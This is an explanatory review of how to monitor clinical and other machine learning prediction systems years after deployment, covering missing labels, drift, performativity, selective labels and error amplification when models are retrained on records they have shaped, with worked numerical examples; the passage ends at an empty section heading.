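# Monitoring machine learning systems years after deployment, when experts stop checking and systems learn from one another

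## What does it take to know that a deployed system still works?

A machine learning system is a computer program that gets its behaviour from examples. During training, developers gather past cases, such as chest scans with a radiologist's diagnosis for each, and an algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs mostly match those diagnoses. During deployment, a hospital, a court or a power company runs the system on new cases, and people act on the results. Developers normally test a system before deployment on cases that they kept out of training. Monitoring means continuing that test for as long as the system is in use, which is hard because new cases arrive without the right answers.

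A label is the recorded answer for a case, such as the diagnosis in a patient's file, the verdict in a court register or the fault an engineer logged. Developers train systems on labels and score predictions against them. Ground truth is what is actually true of the case, which the label may record accurately or inaccurately. If a radiologist overlooked a tumour, the label is "healthy" while the ground truth is a tumour, and a system that correctly flags the scan is scored as wrong.

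To check a system years after deployment, people need independent labels. A label is independent if whoever produced it had not seen the system's output and nobody's action on that output changed the label. Retraining the system on newer data also requires good labels, so it doesn't remove the need for them.

### Where labels come from

Sometimes the label is a later event, such as a patient dying or going home, a borrower repaying a loan, or a pump breaking. Such labels leave less room for opinion, but they take time to arrive. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four clinical systems in one large healthcare organisation and listed the waits: one to three days to learn whether a ward patient had gone to intensive care, three days to two weeks for a sepsis diagnosis, and two to eight weeks for a confirmed diagnosis in outpatient clinics. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful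 Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that timely labels for outcomes such as death are so hard to get that hospitals cannot practically wait for a measured decline before they update a model.

Expert judgement is quicker if an expert has the time. For example, a second pathologist can look at the slide and say what is on it. But experts disagree with one another, so Yousef, Attia and colleagues (2026), in *High Time for Pathology AI*, treat the choice of reference standard as a basic difficulty. Depending on the task, they suggest using a consensus among several pathologists, further laboratory tests, or outcomes where those exist.

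The easiest way to check a deployed system is to compare its output with another system's, which is available immediately for every case. This comparison is more useful when the two systems make mistakes on different cases. If both learned from the same hospital's records, both may miss the same unusual tumour, and their agreement will look like evidence that they are correct.

### A screening system that gets worse

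Suppose a system reads 100,000 scans a year, and 1,000 of them show the disease. Its sensitivity, the share of true cases it catches, is 90%. Its specificity, the share of healthy cases it clears, is 95%. Then its sensitivity drops to 80%.

| | Sensitivity 90% | Sensitivity 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased and flagged | 900 | 800 |
| Diseased and cleared (missed) | 100 | 200 |
| Healthy and flagged | 4,950 | 4,950 |
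| Healthy and cleared | 94,050 | 94,050 |
| All alarms | 5,850 | 5,750 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 15.4% | 13.9% |
| Overall accuracy | 94.95% | 94.85% |

The number of missed cases has doubled, but a department that watches its alarm count would see only about two fewer alarms a week. Chance alone produces changes of that size. Even if the system did not change, the alarm counts for two successive years would differ by 100 or more about one time in three. If specificity also fell from 95% to 94.9% at the same time, the 99 extra false alarms would almost exactly offset the drop.

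Overall accuracy is an even worse guide. It changes by a tenth of a percentage point, and a system that cleared every scan would score 99%, higher than the accuracy in either column. The share of alarms that are correct, which statisticians call the positive predictive value, is more useful, because doctors follow up alarms and so find out which ones were real. It falls here, but it would also fall if false alarms rose or if fewer sick people came for screening, so a hospital that noticed the drop would not know that the system had started to miss more disease.

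The harm is all among the roughly 94,000 people the system cleared. Nobody calls them back, and their scans go unlabelled until symptoms bring some of them in. An expert who re-read 1,000 randomly chosen cleared scans would expect to find about one missed case before the decline and two after it. In departments where radiologists report every film, they may at least happen to find such errors. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, a 2026 article on practice in the United Kingdom, points out that discrepancy audits, a traditional form of quality control, are no longer available once radiologists leave the reporting process.

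Many systems give a probability, which a threshold then turns into a yes or no. Two further measures matter for these systems, discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is the ability to rank sick people above healthy ones. Researchers usually express it as the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly drawn diseased case gets a higher score than a randomly drawn healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Of 100 patients with a stated risk of 20%, about 20 should turn out to have the disease. A system can lose calibration while its discrimination stays the same. Halving every probability, for example, would leave the ranking unchanged but make every stated risk wrong, and a doctor who acts at a fixed threshold would then act on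 fewer people.

### Drift

An unchanged system can get worse because the world around it changes. If X is the information the system receives about a case and Y is the correct answer, two distributions together describe the cases and their answers: P(X), the mix of cases that arrive, and P(Y|X), the probability of each answer given that information. Drift is a change over time in either distribution.

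*Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) gives examples of both kinds of change. The mix of cases changes when a model trained on elderly patients is used on younger ones, though doctors diagnose the disease just as before. The relation between cases and answers changes when a medical body revises its guidelines and a patient with the same test results now gets a different diagnosis. Real events often involve both changes. In an outbreak, more of the arriving patients have the disease, and the same cough is also more likely to mean the disease than it was when the model was trained. The paper classes this separately, as label shift, and it is a common way to lose calibration. A model from a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis may give risk estimates that are too low in a hospital where 20% do.

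Hospitals can cause drift by changing their own practices, and it is hard to predict which changes will matter. Subasri and colleagues used records from seven Toronto hospitals to simulate the deployment of a model that predicts deaths in hospital. At one hospital, the number of orders for two blood tests changed, one for heart strain and one for clotting, and the model's AUROC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12. Two other hospitals switched to a more sensitive version of their test for heart damage, which looks like a bigger change, but the researchers detected no shift.

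### How much do systems decline?

An early attempt at a general answer came from Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*. They took 32 datasets: temperature and humidity in Basel, waiting times at four outpatient facilities, departure delays at 15 American airports, and the prices of 11 shares. To each they applied four standard kinds of model, from a simple linear regression to a neural network, which makes 128 pairs. They then imitated deployment thousands of times. They picked a random date t₀, trained the model on the year before it, and tested it on data from dT days later. The measure was the ratio

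E(dT) = MSE(t₀ + dT) / MSE(t₀)

where MSE is the mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between prediction and result. A ratio of 1 means that the model is as good as on the day it went into use, and 2 means that its error has doubled. Vela and colleagues reported degradation in 91% of the pairs. Some models declined slowly. Others held up for a long time and then broke down abruptly, and in some the typical error stayed low while the spread of errors changed markedly.

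The 91% is a share of model and dataset pairs, not the chance that a given product will fail, and 26 of the 32 datasets were flight delays or share prices. No organisation relied on any of these models, and nobody maintained them during the test. The paper also gives no cut-off for how far the error had to rise before a pair counted. However, Vela and colleagues chose series without sudden jumps and models that began with good predictions, so they did not get their result by picking cases that were bound to fail. Their comparison of two models on the same weather data may be more useful than the 91%. With the same training and test periods, a neural network started to fail after a year of accurate predictions, while a linear model stayed accurate throughout. Somebody who watched only the incoming data could not have told which model was failing.

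Whether a model seems to have declined also depends on what one measures. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, published in July 2026, tested a model that uses emergency triage data to predict which patients a hospital will admit. The researchers trained it on records from 2016 and 2017 and ran it, without retraining, on records from 2018 to 2023. Its AUROC, the usual research measure, averaged 0.875, slightly better than the 0.860 it had in training. But its average daily bed error rose from 0.04 to 7.42, which made it much less useful to a manager deciding how many beds to keep free.

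These are all simulations on old records. Kopanitsa's study covers four systems that clinicians were using, for 18 to 24 months each, with no change to the models or their thresholds. All four got worse. For the system that warns of deterioration on hospital wards, AUROC was 0.82 before deployment, 0.81 in the first six months and 0.78 afterwards. The first drop is within the margin of error. Calibration worsened sooner. Kopanitsa measured it partly by a slope, which is 1 when stated risks are spread as widely as real ones and below 1 when they are spread too widely. The slope fell from 1.01 to 0.88 and then to 0.71. The sepsis system followed almost the same course. In the fourth system, which estimates risk from CT and MR images, it was less clear that calibration worsened first, since AUROC had already fallen from 0.86 to 0.83 within six months.

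This is better evidence about deployment than the 91%, though it comes from a single author and a single organisation, and the systems are anonymous. Staff can also change the outcomes by acting on the scores, a problem that no simulation on old records would show. For the ward system, the outcome was transfer to intensive care within 24 hours, and ward staff were reviewing a list of the patients with high scores. If a high score led them to treat a patient early, and the patient recovered on the ward, the record would show a false alarm. Some of the measured decline could come from cases like that, but the outcome labels alone cannot show how much.

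### Where the worry came from

In 2015, Sculley, Holt and colleagues outlined this problem in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, drawing on their experience of running such systems at Google. Technical debt refers to shortcuts in software engineering that save time now but create more work later. They argued that machine learning creates forms of technical debt that nobody can find by reading the code, including feedback loops. In a feedback loop, a system's outputs alter the data later used to judge or train that system or another one. In a direct loop, a model influences its own future training data. For example, a shop's recommender gets clicks only on the products it displayed. Sculley and colleagues considered hidden loops, in which systems affect each other indirectly, more difficult. For example, if two investment companies each use a model to predict share prices,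 a bug in one model can change how the other company buys and sells, even though the market is their only connection.

Sculley and colleagues also described "undeclared consumers", other systems that quietly take a model's output as an input, perhaps from an open log file. This matters for monitoring because a source of labels that seems separate may be derived from the first system's own output. The paper rests on engineering experience and does not measure how common these problems are. They also suggested comparing the distribution of predicted labels with the distribution of observed ones. They found this simple check surprisingly useful, but conceded that a model that always predicts the average would pass it.

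A related worry, named "intellectual debt" in 2019, is that people use answers without knowing why they are right. This has always happened in medicine. Patients took aspirin for decades before anyone could explain how it worked, and refusing an effective drug for that reason would be silly. But if people know why a method works, they know which changes in the world should make them stop trusting it. Otherwise, they depend on someone continuing to compare its answers with the truth, and organisations often install a system so that people can stop doing that work.

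We can lose the ability to check a system's outputs against independent evidence in three main ways. First, people act on a prediction and thereby change the outcome that would have tested it, an effect known as performativity. Second, systems' outputs enter the records as labels, which people then use to score and retrain other systems. Over several generations of such training, models can stop representing rare cases and then get worse overall, which researchers call model collapse. Third, experts stop reading the scans that the system has cleared, so the independent labels run out. After enough years without practice, the experts may no longer be able to produce good labels.

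## How does acting on a prediction change the evidence about it?

Suppose a hospital uses an alarm to predict which ward patients will deteriorate. It flags 1,000 patients, whose risk is 40% with only the usual care, and doesn't flag another 10,000, whose risk is 2%. If nobody acts on the alarm, 400 of the flagged patients and 200 of the others deteriorate. The alarm's positive predictive value is then 40%, and its sensitivity is 67% (400 of 600).

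Now suppose that staff treat everyone the alarm flags, and that treatment halves their risk. Then 200 flagged patients deteriorate instead of 400. The positive predictive value drops to 20%, and the sensitivity drops to 50%, because the alarm flagged only 200 of the 400 patients who deteriorated. The model and the patients are the same as before, but the model scores worse because treatment prevented half of the deteriorations it correctly predicted.

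Staff could instead take a flag to mean that a patient is beyond help, and withdraw care. The risk among flagged patients might then rise to 60%, and the alarm would score better because withdrawing care had harmed patients.

| | Nobody acts | Treatment halves the risk | Withdrawn care raises the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 400 | 200 | 600 |
| Unflagged patients who deteriorate | 200 | 200 | 200 |
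| Positive predictive value | 40% | 20% | 60% |
| Sensitivity | 67% | 50% | 75% |
| AUROC of the two-level alarm | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Unflagged patients who stay well | 98% | 98% | 98% |

Both responses are examples of performativity. A prediction is self-defeating if the response to it makes the predicted outcome less likely, and self-fulfilling if the response makes that outcome more likely. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes a test for detecting this effect. It counts human experts as predictors too, so a doctor's pessimistic prognosis can be performative even when no computer is involved.

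Monitoring is difficult because real decay can produce the same numbers as successful treatment. For example, a laboratory might change one of its tests, causing the alarm to flag 1,000 patients whose untreated risk is only 20%. If nobody treats them, 200 deteriorate, and the positive predictive value and sensitivity are again 20% and 50%. The hospital should repair the model in that case, but leave it alone if treatment caused the drop.

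### Where this happens in medicine

Some predictions are much more likely than others to change the outcomes they are checked against. A weather forecast doesn't change the weather, and a flag on a chest scan doesn't change whether the patient has a tumour today, though it may affect who gets a biopsy. But doctors want forecasts of what will happen to a patient so that they can change what happens.

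Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe two invented but realistic cases in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*. In the first, doctors prevent the dangerous drop in blood pressure that a sepsis model predicted, so the model appears to have overestimated the risk. They point out that the models paired with the most successful treatments may have the lowest measured accuracy.

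In their second case, by contrast, acting on a prediction helps make it come true. ECMO is a machine that puts oxygen into a patient's blood outside the body. It is scarce and can cause serious complications, so a hospital offers it only to patients with a predicted chance of survival of at least 10%. The model predicts a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant, so the hospital refuses ECMO and the patient dies, as predicted. After a few years of refusals, survival in this group falls to zero, and a model retrained on those records predicts 0%.

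If 9% was the true survival rate with treatment, about 91 of 100 patients refused treatment would have died even with it and nine would have lived, but the records of all 100 look alike. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes the two cases. A "transformative" prophecy changes the outcome, while an "operative" one changes only how the outcome came about. An operative prophecy does the patient less harm, but it also stops doctors from learning, because a death after refusal gives no evidence about what the treatment would have done.

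### When a good score means harm

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, worked out when a harmful model will keep its good score. They call a model self-fulfilling if its AUROC stays the same or rises after deployment, and harmful if some group of patients does worse than under the old treatment policy.

One example concerns radiotherapy for people with end-stage cancer. The treatment eases symptoms but has side effects. A medical centre wants to treat fewer people, so it gives radiotherapy only to those whom a model expects to live longest. The model predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they don't receive the treatment, even though their tumours respond better to it.

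In a made-up example, 100 patients have slow tumours and 100 have fast ones. Of those with slow tumours, 60 survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Of those with fast tumours, 40 survive six months with radiotherapy and 20 without. Before deployment, everyone gets radiotherapy and the model's AUROC is 0.60. After deployment, patients with fast tumours no longer get it, and 20 more of them die within six months. The AUROC rises to 0.71 because the gap in survival between the two groups has widened.

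The formal result assumes a deliberately simple setting. The model uses one yes-or-no feature, the treatment and outcome are also yes or no, and the mix of patients doesn't change. Before deployment, doctors treated either everyone or no one. Afterwards, they treat only one of the two groups defined by that feature. If the treatment helps both groups to some degree and doctors reserve it for those with a good prognosis, the model is certain to be self-fulfilling. If doctors instead give a helpful treatment to those at high risk, the AUROC falls, as it did for the alarm. Both results hold regardless of how well the model ranked patients in the historical data.

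Since only one group's treatment has changed, a wider gap means either that the better-off group improved or that the worse-off group declined. Someone who knows the old policy can work out which:

| Doctors used to treat | Now they treat | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Only low-risk patients | Harm | Benefit |
| No one | Only low-risk patients | Benefit | Harm |
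| Everyone | Only high-risk patients | Benefit | Harm |
| No one | Only high-risk patients | Harm | Benefit |

In numerical experiments, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful self-fulfilling models without assuming extreme treatment effects, and the AUROC of some of these models rose by more than 0.1. The table is meant for working out afterwards whether a hospital did harm by deploying a model without a proper trial, and they don't recommend it for routinely evaluating new models. Real treatment policies are rarely as simple as treating everyone or no one, and the paper leaves mixed policies and features that take many values to future work.

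They also prove that if a model was calibrated on the historical data and is still calibrated after deployment, then either nobody's treatment changed or it changed only where treatment had no effect on the outcome. They conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because a model that led doctors to stop giving radiotherapy to people whose survival it didn't affect would stay calibrated and would spare those people the side effects. But the theorem undermines the common assumption that steady calibration is a sign of a successful deployment.

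Their preferred remedy is a cluster-randomised trial, in which researchers give the model to randomly chosen groups of staff and compare patient outcomes between the groups with and without it. This tests whether the model helps, not whether its predictions are accurate.

### The formal statement

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave the problem its standard mathematical form. Ordinary machine learning assumes that cases come from one fixed distribution, D. They replaced it with D(θ), the distribution of cases and outcomes that results when people use a model with parameters θ, its internal numbers. The "performative risk" of a model is its average error on the data that its own use brings about:

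PR(θ) = E_{Z∼D(θ)} ℓ(Z; θ)

Here Z is a case together with its outcome, E is the average, and ℓ is the loss, a penalty for wrong predictions. The difficulty is that θ appears twice, so adjusting the model changes both its predictions and the cases on which they will be scored.

This leads to two different ideas of a good model. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of all. A performatively stable model, θ_PS, is the best available for the data that it brings about itself:

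θ_PS = argmin_θ E_{Z∼D(θ_PS)} ℓ(Z; θ)

In other words, if someone retrained a stable model on the data from its own deployment, they would get the same model back.

Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show the difference between a stable model and an optimal one. For two kinds of case, X = 1 and X = −1, the model predicts a probability of ½ + θX. The true probability is ½ + μX + εθX, where μ is the real difference between the two kinds and ε is how strongly the prediction affects the outcome. Under squared-error loss, the stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). With no feedback, ε is zero and both values of θ equal μ.

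When μ and ε are both 0.2, the stable model predicts 75% for cases with X = 1, and the outcome happens 75% of the time. The optimal model predicts 83% for the same cases, and the outcome happens 77% of the time. The optimal model is therefore miscalibrated, but its average squared error is lower (0.183 versus 0.188). Its exaggerated predictions push the probability of the outcome further from 50%, which makes the outcome easier to predict.

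Neither idea depends on whether the outcomes are good for people. If the hospital that withdraws care from flagged patients retrained its alarm to give them a risk of 60%, and staff kept withdrawing care, the alarm would be stable and perfectly calibrated, but 200 more patients would still deteriorate than if nobody had acted on it.

Perdomo and colleagues also proved that repeated retraining reaches a stable model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped with one clear lowest point) and a small change in the model produces only a small change in the data. In the coin example, retraining from θ = 0 gives 0.2, then 0.24, then 0.248, and approaches 0.25. A treatment threshold breaks the condition on the data. Suppose staff treat only patients whose predicted risk is above 30%. If the hospital retrained its helpful alarm to give flagged patients a risk of 20%, staff would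 stop treating them and their risk would go back to 40%.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) drops the restriction on how the data respond to the model and proves that a broad class of algorithms that keep updating as data arrive still converge to stability. They may converge to a stable mixture of models, which *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) describes as drawing a model at random from a set before making predictions. The second paper looks for ways to reach such a mixture with fewer deployments, since deploying a new model often costs far more than collecting data.

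It isn't clear how much of this applies to hospitals. The original framework assumes that deploying the same model at two different times produces the same distribution of data. But doctors' trust in an alarm rises or falls as they get used to it, and then the same model produces different data.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Performativity changes the outcomes that people record, but decisions can also distort the evidence by leaving some outcomes unrecorded. This produces selective labels, which exist only for cases that received a particular decision. A bank learns whether an applicant would repay a loan only if it lends the money, and a court learns whether a defendant would reoffend on bail only if it releases them.

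The hospital has this problem too. To check the alarm's original claim, it needs to know what would have happened to each flagged patient under usual care, but it can't observe this for patients whom staff treated because of the alarm.

Scoring the alarm only on untreated patients avoids outcomes altered by treatment, but the resulting estimate can be biased or imprecise. Suppose that staff treat 950 of the 1,000 flagged patients. The other 50 are probably not typical. If nurses held off because these patients looked well, their risk may be 10%, and the alarm will seem to have a positive predictive value of 10% when the true figure is 40%. Even if staff left the 50 untreated purely by chance, the estimate would be imprecise. About 20 of them would be expected to deteriorate, but any number from 13 to 27 would be unsurprising, giving estimates from 26% to 54%.

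Even if the 50 flagged patients left untreated are chosen at random, calculating sensitivity from untreated patients alone gives the wrong result. Among all untreated patients, the alarm flagged about 20 who deteriorated and missed 200. Its sensitivity appears to be 9% instead of the real 67% because the calculation includes all of the unflagged patients but only a twentieth of the flagged ones.

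Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024) note in *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* that better models make this problem worse. If staff have good reason to trust an alarm, they treat almost everyone it flags, and hardly any untreated high-risk patients remain. Evaluating the model on untreated patients can still work for measures such as calibration, which compare people with the same predicted risk, but it needs further assumptions. Assuming that treatment decisions depend only on the prediction, and not also on a nurse's impression of the patient, is enough. Feng and colleagues build a statistical monitoring procedure on such assumptions.

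*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced, and perhaps looking for patients whom doctors treated despite a poor prediction. But doctors who go against a prediction usually have a reason, such as a patient who seems stronger than the prediction implies, so these patients are also a selected group.

In lending, the two distortions can occur together. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) simulates a lender that repeatedly retrains its model while the model affects both applicants' characteristics and their repayment. Training only on accepted applicants was among the worst methods compared. One statistical correction for the missing labels did no better, and its model diverged as it was retrained. The paper's own method did about as well as retraining with every label available, though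 only in a simulated market whose rules the researchers wrote.

### False signs of decay

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, measured how large the false decline could be. They simulated doctors responding to a published model that uses hospital records. When the model flagged an untreated patient, the simulation changed the record to "treated" with some probability. If that patient had also had a bad outcome, the simulation removed the outcome with a second probability. The model's AUROC fell steeply as both probabilities approached 1, although its real performance stayed constant.

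In a second set of simulations, the share of patients receiving the intervention rose by 16 percentage points. Measured sensitivity was off by about 40% of its true value, and positive predictive value by about 65%. These figures depend on the treatment effects assumed in the simulations, so they show how large the bias can get but not how large it usually is.

The negative predictive value, the share of unflagged patients who stay well, is the one measure that doesn't change, provided the model influences staff only through its alarms. In the hospital example it is 98% in every column. Unflagged patients are therefore useful for detecting real decay, though the measure would miss the laboratory change described earlier, which affected only flagged patients. It also becomes unreliable if staff become less careful with patients because the alarm hasn't flagged them.

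Ansari and colleagues correct the other measures by estimating how many bad outcomes the model prevented. For the positive predictive value the formula is

PPV = P(D|A) − CE / P(A)

where P(D|A) is the observed share of flagged patients with the bad outcome, P(A) is the share of patients flagged, and CE is the change that the model caused in the overall rate of bad outcomes. In the hospital example, P(D|A) is 0.20, P(A) is 1,000/11,000 and CE is −200/11,000, so the corrected value is 0.20 + 0.20, or 40%, which is right.

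But a real hospital can only estimate that treatment prevented 200 cases, using either a trial or records. An estimate from records assumes that the hospital has accounted for everything that influences both who gets treated and who recovers, and nobody can test that assumption from the records alone. The correction moves the problem from judging the model to judging the treatment, which may still be progress because a treatment's effect often changes more slowly than a model's accuracy.

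### Are the effects large enough to matter?

One could object that this problem is only theoretical, because if a prediction barely changes what happens to patients, it barely changes the labels either. Staff ignore many alarms, and Balcarcel and colleagues themselves say there is little evidence that prognostic models improve outcomes in intensive care.

Some systems' predictions seem to have little effect on what people do. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* reports a randomised trial of a system that reads heart traces for signs of a weak heart. Doctors who got its results ordered heart ultrasounds for 17.1% of patients, against 17.3% in the control group. Mortality was 4.3% against 4.5%, which is not a significant difference. A before-and-after comparison of this system's accuracy should therefore be fairly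 safe from performativity.

Another trial, described in the systematic review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, found a substantial effect. It randomised 15,965 patients, and in the warning group a similar heart-trace system alerted doctors to patients at high risk of death. Within 90 days, 3.6% of that group had died, against 4.3% of the controls. Among patients the system classed as high-risk, the hazard ratio was 0.69 (margin of error 0.53 to 0.90), meaning that those in the warning group died at about 69% of the rate of comparable controls.

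If treatment had that effect in the ward example, flagged patients' risk would fall from 40% to about 30%. Sensitivity would fall from 67% to 60%, and the AUROC would drop by 0.04, as much as the AUROC of Kopanitsa's ward system fell over its entire deployment. The calibration slope would fall from 1 to 0.87, less than half the decline that Kopanitsa recorded. The example's risks are invented, and the trial measured deaths over 90 days, so this doesn't explain Kopanitsa's results. But an effect as large as the one the randomised trial found can look like the decay that monitoring is meant to catch.

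Evidence on ward alarms supports the same conclusion, though it is weaker. Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, studied 9,938 patients at one academic hospital. An alert system was associated with a fall of 10.4 percentage points in a combined outcome (a call to the rapid response team, transfer to intensive care, or cardiac arrest). This was not a randomised trial, and staff decide when to call the team or transfer a patient, so part of the fall may reflect different decisions about similar patients. Either explanation would mean that the alerts changed the labels used for monitoring.

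*Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* reports that 1.06% of flagged patients whom staff reassessed or treated within 24 hours had an arrest, compared with 2.07% of the other flagged patients. These percentages represent only about 15 and 31 arrests. The comparison may also make the alarm look more effective than it is, because patients who had an arrest before anyone could respond might be counted in the second group.

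Acting on one model's predictions can also change the evidence about another model in the same hospital. HealthDay's *No Universally Effective Model Updating Approach Available in ICU Setting* describes a simulation in which a hospital used one model to predict deaths and another to predict kidney injury. Each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%, because staff who acted on one prediction changed the outcomes the other was predicting.

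Performativity can also be used to excuse a poor model. *From Algorithm to Bedside* describes the record of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals have used. In an outside evaluation, its AUROC was 0.63 and it missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that results like this may look different after allowing for treatment. Suppose, generously, that staff prevented half of the sepsis cases the model caught. Out of 200 patients heading for sepsis, the model would have caught 100, and staff would have prevented sepsis in 50 of them. The evaluation would then have counted 50 patients as caught and 100 as missed, which matches the observed miss rate of two-thirds. The model's true sensitivity would be 50%, so it would still have missed half of the patients it was meant to find.

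## What happens when a system is retrained on records it has shaped?

The usual remedy for drift is to retrain the system on newer cases, and hospitals sometimes need to do this urgently. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* reports that the first wave of COVID-19 changed the pattern of sepsis alerts so much that one hospital temporarily switched its alerts off.

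But the newer cases come from a period when staff were acting on the system's predictions. The hospital therefore has to choose between an old model that no longer fits its patients and a new one trained on outcomes that those actions altered.

### A loop that doesn't settle

In the ward alarm example, 1,000 patients a year have a 40% risk, an extra treatment halves that risk, and staff treat only patients whose predicted risk is above 30%. At the end of each year, developers retrain the model on that year's records, which don't show who received the extra treatment.

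| Year | Predicted risk | Do staff treat? | Patients who deteriorate | Observed risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | Yes | 200 | 20% |
| 2 | 20% | No | 400 | 40% |
| 3 | 40% | Yes | 200 | 20% |
| 4 | 20% | No | 400 | 40% |

Every model in the table matches the records it learned from but is wrong in the year it is used. The usual test before deployment wouldn't reveal the error. If the developers checked the second model on cases held back from year 1, its prediction of 20% would look perfect. Over ten years, 1,000 more patients would deteriorate than if the hospital had never retrained the alarm.

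Pooling all the years doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the developers also have three years of records from before the alarm. The average risk in the pooled data then falls from 40% to 35%, 32% and 30% over the alarm's first three years. In year 4 the alarm stops flagging these patients, and after that it flags them every other year. Its estimate settles near the 30% treatment threshold, which matches neither the patients' risk with treatment nor their risk without it.

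Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021) showed in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* that when a score already prompts treatment, replacing it with an updated one leads to miscalibration.

If the hospital records whom staff treated because of the alarm, developers can estimate that these patients' risk is 20% with treatment and 40% without. The alarm should report the 40%, both to break the loop and because staff need to know the risk if they don't treat the patient. But staff in this example treat everyone the alarm flags, so the 40% can come only from records made before deployment. If better routine care later reduced the untreated risk to 25%, developers couldn't detect this from the new records.

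### When mistakes become labels

In the ward example, correct alarms disappear from the records because treatment works. Wrong alarms can appear correct in the records if people's responses make them come true. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) simulated this in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, using records of 31,269 intensive care patients from a Boston hospital, about 10% of whom died. In their scenario, a model wrongly predicts that a patient will die, doctors switch the patient to palliative care, and the patient dies, so the record shows a correct prediction.

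Researchers trained a model on the earliest records, dated 1996 and 1997, and followed its performance on records up to 2019. (The dates are approximate to protect patients' privacy.) Without feedback, a model updated every year did much better than one that was never updated, but with feedback it did worse.

The simulation varied how much doctors trusted the model. Under "blind trust", every false prediction of death became a recorded death. Under "constant trust", this happened with a fixed probability between 50% and 90%. Under "conditional trust", the probability was one minus the model's latest false positive rate, which is the share of patients the model expects to die among those who would survive with treatment. Under blind trust, the false positive rate kept growing with further updates, and lower trust slowed the growth.

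A small calculation shows why the false positive rate grows. Suppose 900 of 1,000 patients would survive with treatment and the model wrongly flags 180 of them, a false positive rate of 20%. All 180 get palliative care and die, so the records contain only 720 survivors. The developers then reset the threshold to flag 20% of recorded survivors, which adds 144 patients to the 180 already flagged. Among the next 1,000 patients, the model will wrongly flag 324, or 36% of those who would have survived with treatment. Two updates later the rate is 59%, although the developers aimed for 20% every time. Adam and colleagues pooled new records with the original ones, which slows the increase.

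The AUROC can fail to show the problem at all because it measures only ranking. In the calculation above, the threshold moves but the order of the patients doesn't, so the AUROC measured against the true outcomes stays the same while hundreds more people get a false prediction of death. When Adam and colleagues updated a logistic regression, a simple linear model, 50 times, its AUROC held steady while its false positive rate climbed. They recommend monitoring the false positive rate instead, but someone has to measure it on labels that the model hasn't altered.

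Even a check against old, clean labels was falsely reassuring in one case. Under conditional trust, the simulated doctors judged the model by its false positive rate on the original training data. This worked for one type of model but not for a random forest. The random forest's threshold rose so quickly that it flagged few of the old patients and so produced few false positives among them, and the doctors trusted it more as its performance on new patients got worse.

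How developers retrain also matters. An earlier study of the same hospital found that refitting on only the past year's data was the best way to handle a change of record system. In the feedback scenario that Adam and colleagues tested, this was one of the worst methods, because it discards the labels from before deployment. The best remedy they tried was to leave every new patient the model had flagged out of the retraining data. They describe their scenario as a worst-case analysis, and it is narrow because few predictions lead directly to the withdrawal of treatment.

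Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) named the process "error amplification" in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, and used a second simulation to study which choices make it worse. They assumed that every false positive was recorded as a positive, as if no human checked the system's decisions. They used the intensive care records, a dataset on income and a dataset on credit risk.

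When the initial false positive rate was 20%, a neural network with four hidden layers deteriorated much faster than a logistic regression because its flexibility let it fit the false labels more closely. With clean labels and enough data, the neural network was the better model. At an initial rate of 10%, there was no clear difference between the two. Developers often pick the threshold with the best F1 score, which combines sensitivity with positive predictive value, but on the intensive care data this gave a false positive rate of 19%. A threshold with a slightly lower F1 score and a false positive rate of 9% gave better results over most of the period.

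Perhaps their most useful finding for monitoring is that false labels of this kind are hard to detect afterwards. On the income data, three statistical methods could find labels that the researchers had corrupted at random, but were worse at finding labels that the model had corrupted. On the credit data, none of them beat chance at finding the model's errors. A random error tends to stand out from similar cases, whereas the model's errors occur where the model already predicts a positive. A deteriorating model can seem to improve when it is scored against such labels.

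In a silent trial, a hospital runs a model on new patients without showing anyone the results. This can't detect error amplification, because nobody acts on the predictions. Adam and colleagues suggest asking doctors for their opinion just before and just after they see a prediction, for a random fraction of patients. The earlier opinion is an independent label, and the difference between the two shows how much the model influenced the doctor.

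### One system can spoil another's data

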